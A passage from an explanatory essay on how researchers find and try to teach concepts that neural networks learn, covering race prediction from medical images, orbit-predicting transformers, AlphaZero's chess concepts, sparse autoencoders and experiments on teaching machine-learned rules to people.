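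Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious explanations:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses, in one chest X-ray collection | 0.54–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | at most 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with the bone density information removed (Black patients) | 0.95–0.96 |

The networks also worked when all the images came from a single hospital or a single type of machine. They usually needed only a ninth of the image. They still performed well after filtering left no anatomy visible, and did better than chance on images of only 4 × 4 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues could not find any feature or region that explained the result.

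A later study of heart ultrasound suggests that networks may detect race indirectly. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on videos from one hospital system and tested them on another. The networks predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.85, but race only weakly, at 0.63–0.71. They then changed the training data so that more of the white patients were men and more of the other patients were women, which meant the networks could predict race by detecting sex. As both proportions approached 100%, the AUC for race rose towards 0.84, the AUC for sex in this experiment. A simple model given only the patients' other illnesses predicted race with an AUC of 0.62.

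This cannot be the whole explanation for X-rays, because age, sex, disease and build together predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.65. However, an image may contain much more detail about a person's build and health than a medical record does. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which are simpler data than X-rays.

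Nobody knows if the networks that identify race from X-rays use one reusable idea or hundreds of weak clues, so it is too early to say they have a concept. Doctors also shouldn't want to learn it. Gichoya and colleagues stress that race is a social category, and they see the finding as a risk because a diagnostic network could use race without anyone noticing. Doctors have since named a few other features that networks found in medical images, and those are better candidates for teaching.

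### Image features that people cannot see

Ordinary photographs also contain useful patterns that people can't see. Researchers can make a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat by changing the picture too slightly for anyone to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that these changes contain real information about cats, whereas many had thought the network was malfunctioning.

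Researchers altered thousands of pictures, in ways people can't see, so that a neural network misclassified them. They labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, almost every label was wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. It classified about 63% correctly in a collection with ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. The new network could have learned this only from the invisible patterns, so those patterns must also occur in normal pictures of cats.

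The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such patterns should count as knowledge or as artefacts, meaning by-products of how a network processes images. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact of the camera and not part of the scene, but a photographer who understands it can tell that a bright light is nearby. An artefact can therefore be a reliable clue, so accurate predictions alone do not show that a pattern exists outside the network.

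Researchers can test a pattern by changing the camera, the collection of images and the type of network, then checking whether the pattern still predicts. The pattern that predicts race in X-rays persisted across hospitals and body parts, so it is not a quirk of one scanner. But it could still come from some common medical practice rather than from the body. Researchers would have to identify the pattern to know which.

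### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network can make nearly perfect predictions without having the concept that scientists would use. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems.

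Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new solar systems. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers trained it a little more, this time to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy to learn for a network that already represents force.

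The network did badly. Vafa and colleagues then searched for the formula that best described its predictions of the force's strength. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Four other samples gave four different formulas, all incorrect. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

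A concept that a network learns may be incomplete, keeping only what the training task needed. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, yet it frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves and little more.

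*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a direct reply, attributes much of the failure to the design of Vafa's network. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring labels meant neighbouring places. It only partly learned the order, and without accurate distances it could not compute 1/r². Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network was given.

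| Past positions visible | Variation in force that probes recover | Variation in the ellipse's shape that probes recover |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |

With a long history the network learned Kepler's ellipses, and with a short one it learned Newton's force. There is a simple reason for the second result. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

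A network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two. Scientists studying an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose or, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, what to probe for.

The reply also does not show that the new network would pass the original test, which measured whether a network could apply Newton's mechanics to a new task. But it does show that a network can learn a concept other than Newton's. The network with the long history represented ellipses, and it made more accurate long-range predictions than the other network.

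Video models give another reason not to read too much into a failure. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, trained six of them on clips of lamps hanging from a shaking ceiling, without building in any physics. A real pendulum takes longer to swing back and forth when it swings more widely. For a maximum angle θ, in radians, the time is about

T × (1 + θ²/16),

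where T is the time for a very small swing. A swing of 60° takes 7.1% longer than one of 10°. Five of the six models reproduced this effect, although it accounted for less than 1% of the squared movement in the training clips.

Four of those five succeeded only after seeing two seconds of earlier motion. Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60°, one of them left the lamp motionless. The model could continue a swing correctly but could not infer from one picture that the lamp should start swinging. Someone testing it only with still pictures would have wrongly concluded that it had not learned how pendulums move.

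Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the model. This is a weaker standard than having a concept that works elsewhere. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), a benchmark, tested five types of model in 25 settings. It found that their ability depended heavily on the setting, and that more data or larger models did not reliably fix this. *Physics Steering* (2025) is more encouraging. It took the difference between a physics model's internal activity in two contrasting conditions and found that the resulting direction also worked in unrelated physical systems. This is close to a reusable concept, but people already had names for the conditions that produced it.

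### When a hidden concept rearranges known ones

A new concept may also change how familiar ones fit together. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. Going deeper puts the traveller on a smaller sphere, so both distances shrink. On a globe of radius 1, a point on the equator is about 1.57 from each pole along the surface. At a depth of 0.1, each distance is about 1.41. To a traveller who lacks the concept of depth, these measurements seem to contradict each other.

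Parisini and colleagues call this concept frustration. A hidden concept is frustrating when the relation it implies between two known concepts has the opposite sign to the one people expect. Here, people expect a negative relation, because the two distances normally move in opposite directions. But depth, the hidden concept, is negatively related to each distance, and the product of two negatives is positive, so changes in depth make the distances move together.

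To look for concepts that people lack, one study compared the directions that a model uses for named human concepts with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activity into many features without being told what to look for. The study gave more weight to directions that affected the model's answer. In simulations, a model that could use only the named concepts was less accurate under frustration, where a hidden concept contradicts the known relations. An unrestricted network did about equally well whether the hidden concept contradicted those relations or reinforced them.

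Parisini and colleagues also tried the method on real data. In one task a model had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment were opposites, but the strength of the sentiment rose with both. In another task a model had to tell gulls from terns by their colour and shape, with wing pattern as the missing concept. When they added the missing concept, the measured frustration between the other two fell in both tasks.

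The evidence is still limited. The p-value was 0.0488 in each task, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten training runs whose data overlapped. The researchers had also deliberately left out concepts they already knew. The method may be able to detect that a list of concepts is incomplete, but it has not yet found a concept that nobody knew. The study did not test people, who might find a frustrating concept especially hard to accept because they would first have to revise ideas that had worked well for them.

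## How is an unnamed concept found inside a neural network?

A probe can only detect a concept that someone has already defined. Finding an unnamed concept requires another way to identify which directions in latent space matter. Schut and colleagues did this by comparing the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with those it rejected. Researchers who study language models more often use sparse autoencoders, which learn a set of directions and rebuild each of the network's representations from only a few of them.

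### Comparing chosen lines with rejected ones

Before it moves, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible sequences of moves and replies. For each move in the tree, it keeps an estimate of who is winning and a count of how often the search has visited that move. It then chooses the line that comes out best.

Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero chose this line for a reason, and that the reason corresponds to a direction in latent space. The line may make White's pieces more active, for example, or prevent the loss of a pawn. But if two lines are about equally good, the choice between them is arbitrary, and comparing them wouldn't reveal a concept. The researchers therefore used only rejected lines that AlphaZero had rated clearly worse (by at least 0.2 on its evaluation scale), visited clearly less often, or both.

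They then looked for the sparsest vector that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T.

Here v is the unknown concept vector, with one number for each output of the layer. The index t counts moves along a line, and the comparison ends at step T, which is either 5 or 10. The vector z⁺ₜ is the network's representation of the position at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its representation at the same step of the rejected line. The product v · z⁺ₜ is the chosen position's score for the concept. For a line that prevents the concept instead of building it up, the inequality is reversed.

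The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of v's entries, ignoring minus signs, so (0, −1, 1) has a norm of 2. Minimising it pushes most entries to exactly zero. Schut and colleagues use this to meet their requirement that a concept be a unit, with everything irrelevant removed.

A vector of zeros satisfies the formula as printed, since 0 ≥ 0, and has the smallest possible norm, so another condition is needed to exclude it. Schut and colleagues do not state the condition they use. A standard one requires the chosen line to score at least 1 more than the rejected line at every step, so that v · (z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ) ≥ 1.

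Suppose, with that condition, that a layer has only two numbers and that the lines are two steps long:

| Step (invented figures) | Chosen line, z⁺ | Rejected line, z⁻ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 4) | (2, 2) | (−1, 2) |

The vector with the smallest norm that works at step 1 alone is (1/3, 0), which attributes AlphaZero's choice to the layer's first number. But at step 2 this vector scores the chosen line 1/3 and the rejected line 2/3, which ranks them in the wrong order. The smallest vector that works at both steps is (0, 1/2). It scores the chosen line 1.5 at step 1 and 2 at step 2, and the rejected line 0.5 and 1. The vector (0.2, 0.6) also works at both steps, but its norm is 0.8 instead of 0.5 because it includes the first number unnecessarily.

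Each extra comparison rules out more wrong vectors, so Schut and colleagues also used rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. But one position supplies at most a few dozen conditions, while v has 16,384 entries at layer 19. With so many more entries than conditions, some vector will nearly always fit, whether or not a concept underlies AlphaZero's plan. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position.

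The method can find concepts that are already known. The researchers fitted vectors to labelled examples, then checked how often the inequality held on examples not used for fitting, where a random vector would be right about half the time. At layer 19, it held 99% of the time for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes such as open files, and 76% for the concepts in Stockfish's formula. Ten examples were often enough for the piece concepts. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's representations in the direction of a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme, so these vectors can influence its moves.

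### Where to look

Schut and colleagues wanted advanced ideas, so they searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One was the final version, and the other was an earlier version rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale used in chess. A player with a 75-point advantage should take about 61% of the points in their games. The search found 3,974 such positions in 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself. AlphaZero learned whatever separates the two versions late, when it already played very well, but grandmasters could still know it.

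The researchers also had to choose which layers to search. They took 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, ran them through AlphaZero's network, and compared the rank of the two sets of representations at several layers. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. For example, if each representation in a layer had three numbers and the third was always the sum of the first two, the rank would be 2.

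| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a rank about 5% higher than human games at layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into a part that suggests moves and a part that estimates who is winning. The gap is smaller at layer 23, in the part that suggests moves. Schut and colleagues therefore searched these two layers. They treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, and the gap as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games. They argue that greater variety in the positions does not explain the gap, because the raw positions from AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank than those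 from human games.

That evidence is weak because rank counts every independent variation, useful or not. The rank of the human games rises from 730 at the input to 7,857 at layer 19, but this mostly reflects how the network mixes its inputs and is unlikely to be a count of the concepts grandmasters use. AlphaZero also trained only on its own games, so its network may respond in more varied ways to the kinds of position that arise in them. Two sets of positions can have the same rank at the input and still be very different.

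A more basic problem is that grandmasters' games don't show everything they know. If every grandmaster knows how to punish a certain mistake, nobody makes it, and the punishment never appears in the games. The comparison is a reasonable way to decide which layers to search, but it cannot show that a direction found there is new to people.

### Teaching the concept to another network

Before involving people, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept helped another network solve new cases. For each candidate vector, they gathered prototypes, which were other positions from AlphaZero's games where the chosen line scored higher on that vector than a rejected one. They randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set.

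The student was an older version of AlphaZero. The researchers picked the latest version that agreed with the final one about the best move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that the student could play chess but apparently lacked the concept. During the lesson, the student adjusted its weights to make its move probabilities more like the teacher's. If the teacher gives move m a probability p(m) and the student gives it q(m), training reduces the sum over all moves of

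p(m) × log(p(m) / q(m)),

which is zero when the two agree completely. The researchers then measured how often the student picked the teacher's move on the test positions, which it had not seen.

Students might improve simply from seeing a stronger player's moves, whatever concept those moves illustrate. To check for this, Schut and colleagues taught other students with random positions from AlphaZero's games, along with AlphaZero's preferred moves. Students who had studied a concept's prototypes did better on that concept's test than students taught with random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

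The grandmasters' experiment had no such control. Even in the experiment that did, students who studied prototypes improved more on random positions than students who studied random positions. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from the prototypes being more instructive in general, rather than from the concept they shared. A concept that a network can learn from examples may still be too hard for a person to learn.

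This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to choosing a student with less than 20% agreement, so it does not measure how many candidates the students tried and failed to learn.

### Scoring novelty

The last filter asks whether a concept vector is easier to build from directions that are common in AlphaZero's games than from directions that are common in human games. For each set of games, Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions in which the representations vary. They tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first k of these directions and measured the squared error that remained. Then

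novelty score = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games.

For example, suppose the concept vector is (0, 1), the human games supply the single direction (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games supply the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The multiple of (1, 0) closest to the concept vector is zero, so the human error is 1. The closest multiple of (0.6, 0.8) is 0.8 times that direction, which leaves an error of 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.64.

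Schut and colleagues repeated the calculation for many values of k and kept a concept only if its score was positive every time. This novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 were teachable, and 17 or 18 of those passed the filter. The researchers chose from the remaining concepts when making the puzzles they gave to grandmasters.

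The novelty score has the same weakness as the rank comparison: it measures distance from human games rather than from human knowledge. It also sets no minimum margin, so a concept that fits AlphaZero's games only slightly better than human games will pass, provided it does so for every k. The teachability filter is much more informative than the novelty filter, because a vector can be unusual without being useful.

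### Sparse autoencoders

The AlphaZero method depends on a record of the lines the program rejected during its search, which most networks don't have. A sparse autoencoder needs only the network's representations of many inputs. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applied the technique to a chess program, building on Schut and colleagues' idea of concepts that run through a sequence of positions. Most research with sparse autoencoders, however, concerns language models.

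A single number in a language model's layer is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents more things than the layer has numbers. It can do this by giving each thing its own direction. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few things are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the separate directions.

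Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns a representation x of 2,304 numbers into a list f of 73,728 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each place in the long list is a feature, and the number there is the feature's strength for this input. The second half, the decoder, holds a direction in the original latent space for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds them up to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. In its simplest form, training minimises the loss

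‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of the feature strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Suppose a layer has two numbers, x is (3, 4), and an autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features rebuild x exactly, and so does a strength of 5 on the third alone. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

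The result is a list of numbered, unnamed features. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a quality that an input either has or lacks. A feature is interpretable if its strength tracks a single concept.

A language model usually labels the features. Korznikov and colleagues gave a model up to 15 texts that activated a feature most strongly and asked it for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then gave a separate model that description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to predict which ones did. The second model's accuracy is the feature's label score, and random guessing would give 0.5.

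### Do the same features appear every time?

If a feature belongs to the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one with a counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, which was tested with a larger autoencoder. Some features found by only one autoencoder still had high label scores.

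Autoencoders that used the L1 penalty had a larger share of their features in common than TopK ones did. Among TopK autoencoders for Pythia, larger ones had a smaller share in common, so adding features does not produce one definitive list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide latent space, not a complete inventory of what the network uses.

Comparing two runs cannot show whether a feature usually appears or appeared twice by luck. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%.

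Removing a set of stable features also damaged the reconstruction, and the language model's predictions, much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The labels of unstable features often referred to surface details, with 38.9% mentioning fragments of words, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues got more encouraging results than Paulo and Belrose, partly because they used a small autoencoder with 16,384 features. They also pooled features from several runs and used the ones that recurred most as the starting point for a new autoencoder, which was more stable and reconstructed the network's activity about as well as before. Someone looking for machine-only concepts could do the same and set aside any feature that appears in only one run.

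### Comparison with random features

A feature can recur or have a convincing label without being something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the label scores were similar to those for trained models. Text has patterns, and even a random network preserves some of them. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison using recurrence as the measure and found a clear difference, with few features stable across runs for a random GPT-2.

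Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze the feature directions or the encoder's weights at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. If training discovers real features, these restricted autoencoders should do much worse than fully trained ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Closest baseline |
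|---|---|---|
| Share of variation that the reconstruction captures | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy at detecting a named concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are less damning than they look because the strongest baseline was only partly random. Training could rotate each of its directions up to about 37 degrees from the starting direction (a cosine similarity of 0.8), and so could determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length. With completely frozen directions or encoders, reconstruction fell to about 0.6. Completely frozen directions also did worse at changing facts, scoring 0.57–0.62. They still detected named concepts about as well as trained ones, probably because some of the tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

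Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions appearing far more often than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. All four captured 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. A useful idea that experts have overlooked is more likely to be rare than common, so an autoencoder may miss it.

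Korznikov and colleagues intend this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. Good reconstruction and a plausible label are not enough evidence that a feature is real. A feature deserves more trust if it recurs across runs, disappears when the network is random, and affects the network's output.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

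Sparse autoencoders have done badly in some large practical tests. Peng and colleagues describe one evaluation with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A simple classifier using the original representation did at least as well as one using the autoencoder's features. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, prompting a language model worked better than using an autoencoder, both for detecting a concept in a text and for making the model write about it. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

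Peng and colleagues point out that in all of these tasks, the researcher names the concept in advance. An autoencoder adds little there, because its reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original representation. They argue that it is useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it produces a list of candidates. A classifier cannot do this, because someone must first tell it what to classify. For example, researchers have used autoencoders to find which qualities of a headline predict clicks, and which concepts a language model represents while it adds two numbers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites a biological example, in which an autoencoder helped to identify possible signs of disease in a model of epigenetic data.

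The argument is sound, but only for a modest sense of "unknown". Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer beforehand. One of their examples is surprise, which everyone understands, though a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks. Finding out that a familiar concept matters is useful, and often what a scientist wants, but it is different from finding a concept that only the machine has.

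Unreliable individual features are also less of a problem for discovery than for compiling a complete inventory of a network's concepts, which is impossible with a method that misses most of the rare ones. Someone looking for a few good hypotheses can tolerate many false leads if there is an independent way to test them, such as a new experiment or a student that has to solve new problems.

### Curved concepts and missing words

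The AlphaZero method and sparse autoencoders both look for concepts as straight directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents many concepts along curves and curved surfaces. It arranges the days of the week in a loop, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface where hue runs around the bowl. The shape affects the model's behaviour. When the researchers gradually moved a representation from the model's typical "Wednesday" to its typical "Thursday", the probabilities of its answers also changed smoothly.

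A single direction cannot capture a loop. Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0), and score each with the vector (1, 0):

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Tuesday and Sunday get the same score, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. A second direction would separate the days in each pair, but neither direction alone represents "day of the week".

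An autoencoder can cover the loop with several features, each active on one stretch of it. A person inspecting these features might see one for Tuesday and another for the weekend without noticing that the features form a cycle. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders often mix such local features with broader ones, so a feature's label may be misleading on its own.

This may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. Two autoencoders can divide the same loop into features at different places and reconstruct it equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that individual unstable features rarely recurred, but together they occupied much the same region of latent space in every run. In an artificial data set where 20 of the 100 true features lay in one plane, the autoencoders kept finding the plane but rarely the same features within it, so a feature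 that fails to recur may still capture part of a real structure.

Bhalla and colleagues propose looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered the shapes they had planted in artificial data. They consider it unreliable on real networks, where many features belong to more than one pattern, but think it is the best option for now. The AlphaZero method has no equivalent yet. It also assumes that one concept explains a whole plan, although a plan may combine several.

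Labels introduce a different bias, because they are limited to words that people already have. For example, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) finds features in an image model with a sparse autoencoder, then names them by comparing them with the words in a large vocabulary. A feature for something that has no word gets the name of the closest known thing. A language model can describe a feature more flexibly, but it also learned its words from people.

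Schut and colleagues selected concepts without using labels, then tried to interpret them. They describe one concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such descriptions oversimplify. They also drew a graph linking new concept vectors to known ones that tend to occur in the same positions. The graph contained 29% of all possible links, so the average concept was linked to more than 200 others. These links can suggest that a concept relates to space or recapturing pieces, but they don't define it.

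The label score makes the bias worse, because researchers use it to decide which features are worth attention. If a feature responds to something people have no words for, the language model will describe it badly, the description will predict the feature's activity badly, and the score will be low. Meaningless features also score low, so anyone who discards low-scoring features to remove noise could also discard machine-only concepts. Recurrence across training runs and a student network's progress can help separate these concepts from noise, since neither test requires a name.

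## In what form can a machine's concept be taught?

A concept vector from AlphaZero is a list of 16,384 numbers, and no one can get better at chess by reading it. To teach the concept, someone must put it into a form people can study. Researchers have tried or proposed five forms: chosen examples, written rules, new words, conversation with the machine, and translation of its internal activity into text. The best evidence about human learners is about written rules, which have helped some people, made no difference to others and left some worse off.

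### Chosen examples

A learner can study solved cases and try to work out what they have in common. This requires no verbal explanation, so it suits a concept that has no name, and Schut and colleagues used it to teach grandmasters. But any small set of examples has many things in common, so the learner may pick the wrong one. A player who sees AlphaZero give up a pawn in four positions may think the lesson is about pawns, when it is about the squares the pawns leave open.

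Machine teaching is a field that computes which examples to show. If A(S) is what a learner concludes from a set of examples S, the teacher wants the smallest S for which

A(S) = the target concept.

Suppose the concept is "at least 38", for whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the learner already assumes there is a cut-off. After seeing twenty random numbers, each marked as in or out, the learner typically still has nine or ten possible cut-offs left. A learner who chooses which numbers to ask about, halving the possibilities each time, needs up to seven questions. A teacher who knows the answer can teach it with two examples, by showing that 37 is out and 38 is in.

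This works only if the teacher is right about how the learner thinks. A learner who suspects that the concept also has an upper limit could conclude from the same two examples that it means "from 38 to 50". The teacher would then have to add that 100 is included. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) note in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that the learner in this research is usually a computer model of a person. It would be much harder to model a grandmaster looking at chess positions than someone guessing a cut-off. The student network that Schut and colleagues used to filter concepts is a rough substitute, but a person may learn something different from the same positions.

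The strongest examples of a concept, its prototypes, may also not be the best ones for teaching it. The prototypes of "at least 38" would be numbers like 98, 99 and 100, which don't show that the cutoff is 38. A chess player who has seen only prototypes might recognise a plan when it is clearly right but also try it where it fails. Pairs of nearly identical positions, where AlphaZero follows the plan in only one, would show where the plan stops applying.

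### Written rules

A learner who is given a rule doesn't have to guess the pattern. Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that produces rules directly. It takes examples that fit a concept, examples that don't, and some background facts, then searches for a short logic program that covers all the examples that fit and none of the others. People can read the program or a translation of it into ordinary language.

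Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested this on people in 2018 with a relational rule, which describes how things are related to each other. For example, "a grandparent is a parent of a parent" is a relational rule. Participants could not infer the study's rule from examples, but they could apply it to new cases after reading the version a machine had learned. Ai and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that a system could meet Michie's ultra-strong standard.

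Long rules are less useful. Early programs learned to judge chess endgames using decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, but chess experts had trouble understanding the trees. Another early program kept each definition to about seven clauses, following an estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

### The cognitive window

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues studied when a machine's rule becomes harmful rather than helpful. They used the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming cells that contain resources. A player wins by holding three cells on one island or three of the same resource. The game is noughts and crosses with a different layout, so most people can't rely on what they already know.

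Their program, MIPlain, learned to win at noughts and crosses by playing it. Its rules rely on the idea of a pair, which is two marks by one player in a line whose third square is empty:

| X can win in | Rule for X's next move |
|---|---|
| One move | Complete a line |
| Two moves | Leave X with two pairs and O with none |
| Three moves | Leave X with exactly one pair, so that O's block allows the two-move rule |

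Suppose X starts in the top-left corner and O replies in the middle of the top row. X takes the bottom-left corner, which makes one pair, and O has to block it in the middle of the left column. X then takes the bottom-right corner. This makes two pairs, one along the bottom row and one on the diagonal, and O can block only one.

The rule lets a player with five empty squares check whether they can force a win in two moves by counting pairs on five boards, instead of examining up to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences.

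A machine's theory can help a learner only if it falls within the cognitive window, which sets two limits. The theory must have few enough parts for people to take in, and applying it must not require the learner to keep track of too much. If following the theory takes more effort than solving the problem unaided, it is counterproductive.

Trials on two simple games supported this. People who learned with a theory inside the window did significantly better than people who taught themselves. Those who learned with a theory outside the window did significantly worse than the self-taught, so a correct explanation can hinder learning.

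People could learn MIPlain's rules because the researchers had given the program the idea of a pair. An earlier program, MIGO, did not have this idea. It learned correct rules, but they define a winning move by what the opponent cannot do next, so a person has to search through the opponent's possible replies. If only a machine had the concept, nobody would know in advance which idea to supply.

Teaching a concept as a rule also works only if someone can write down the machine's knowledge as rules. A faithful set of rules for AlphaZero would be far outside anyone's cognitive window.

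### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier trials, experts wrote templates that turned programs into readable explanations, and each new subject needed new templates. Ai and colleagues tried to automate the translation in the circuit study, where learners had to choose a test to help them find a faulty gate. A logic program learned the strategy in five stages, using one circuit for each. Two coding models translated the programs into plain English, and a reasoning model combined their versions into one explanation.

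Three language models then judged these explanations. They preferred them to ones from a reasoning model working alone and to the templates that had helped people in earlier trials on other tasks. The researchers checked the top quarter by hand. For one task, some of the highly rated explanations made the serious error of ignoring the circuit's structure, so the researchers chose a correct one.

They recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took very long to answer the questions. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 taught themselves from examples, 62 also received the explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations by experts. Everyone saw whether their practice answers were right. The exam had 15 questions, five each on circuits, water pipes and ordered lists. A learner scored 1 for picking the most informative test and 0 for picking one that would reveal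 nothing.

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists). With 40 and 62 people in the two main groups, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit from the explanations.

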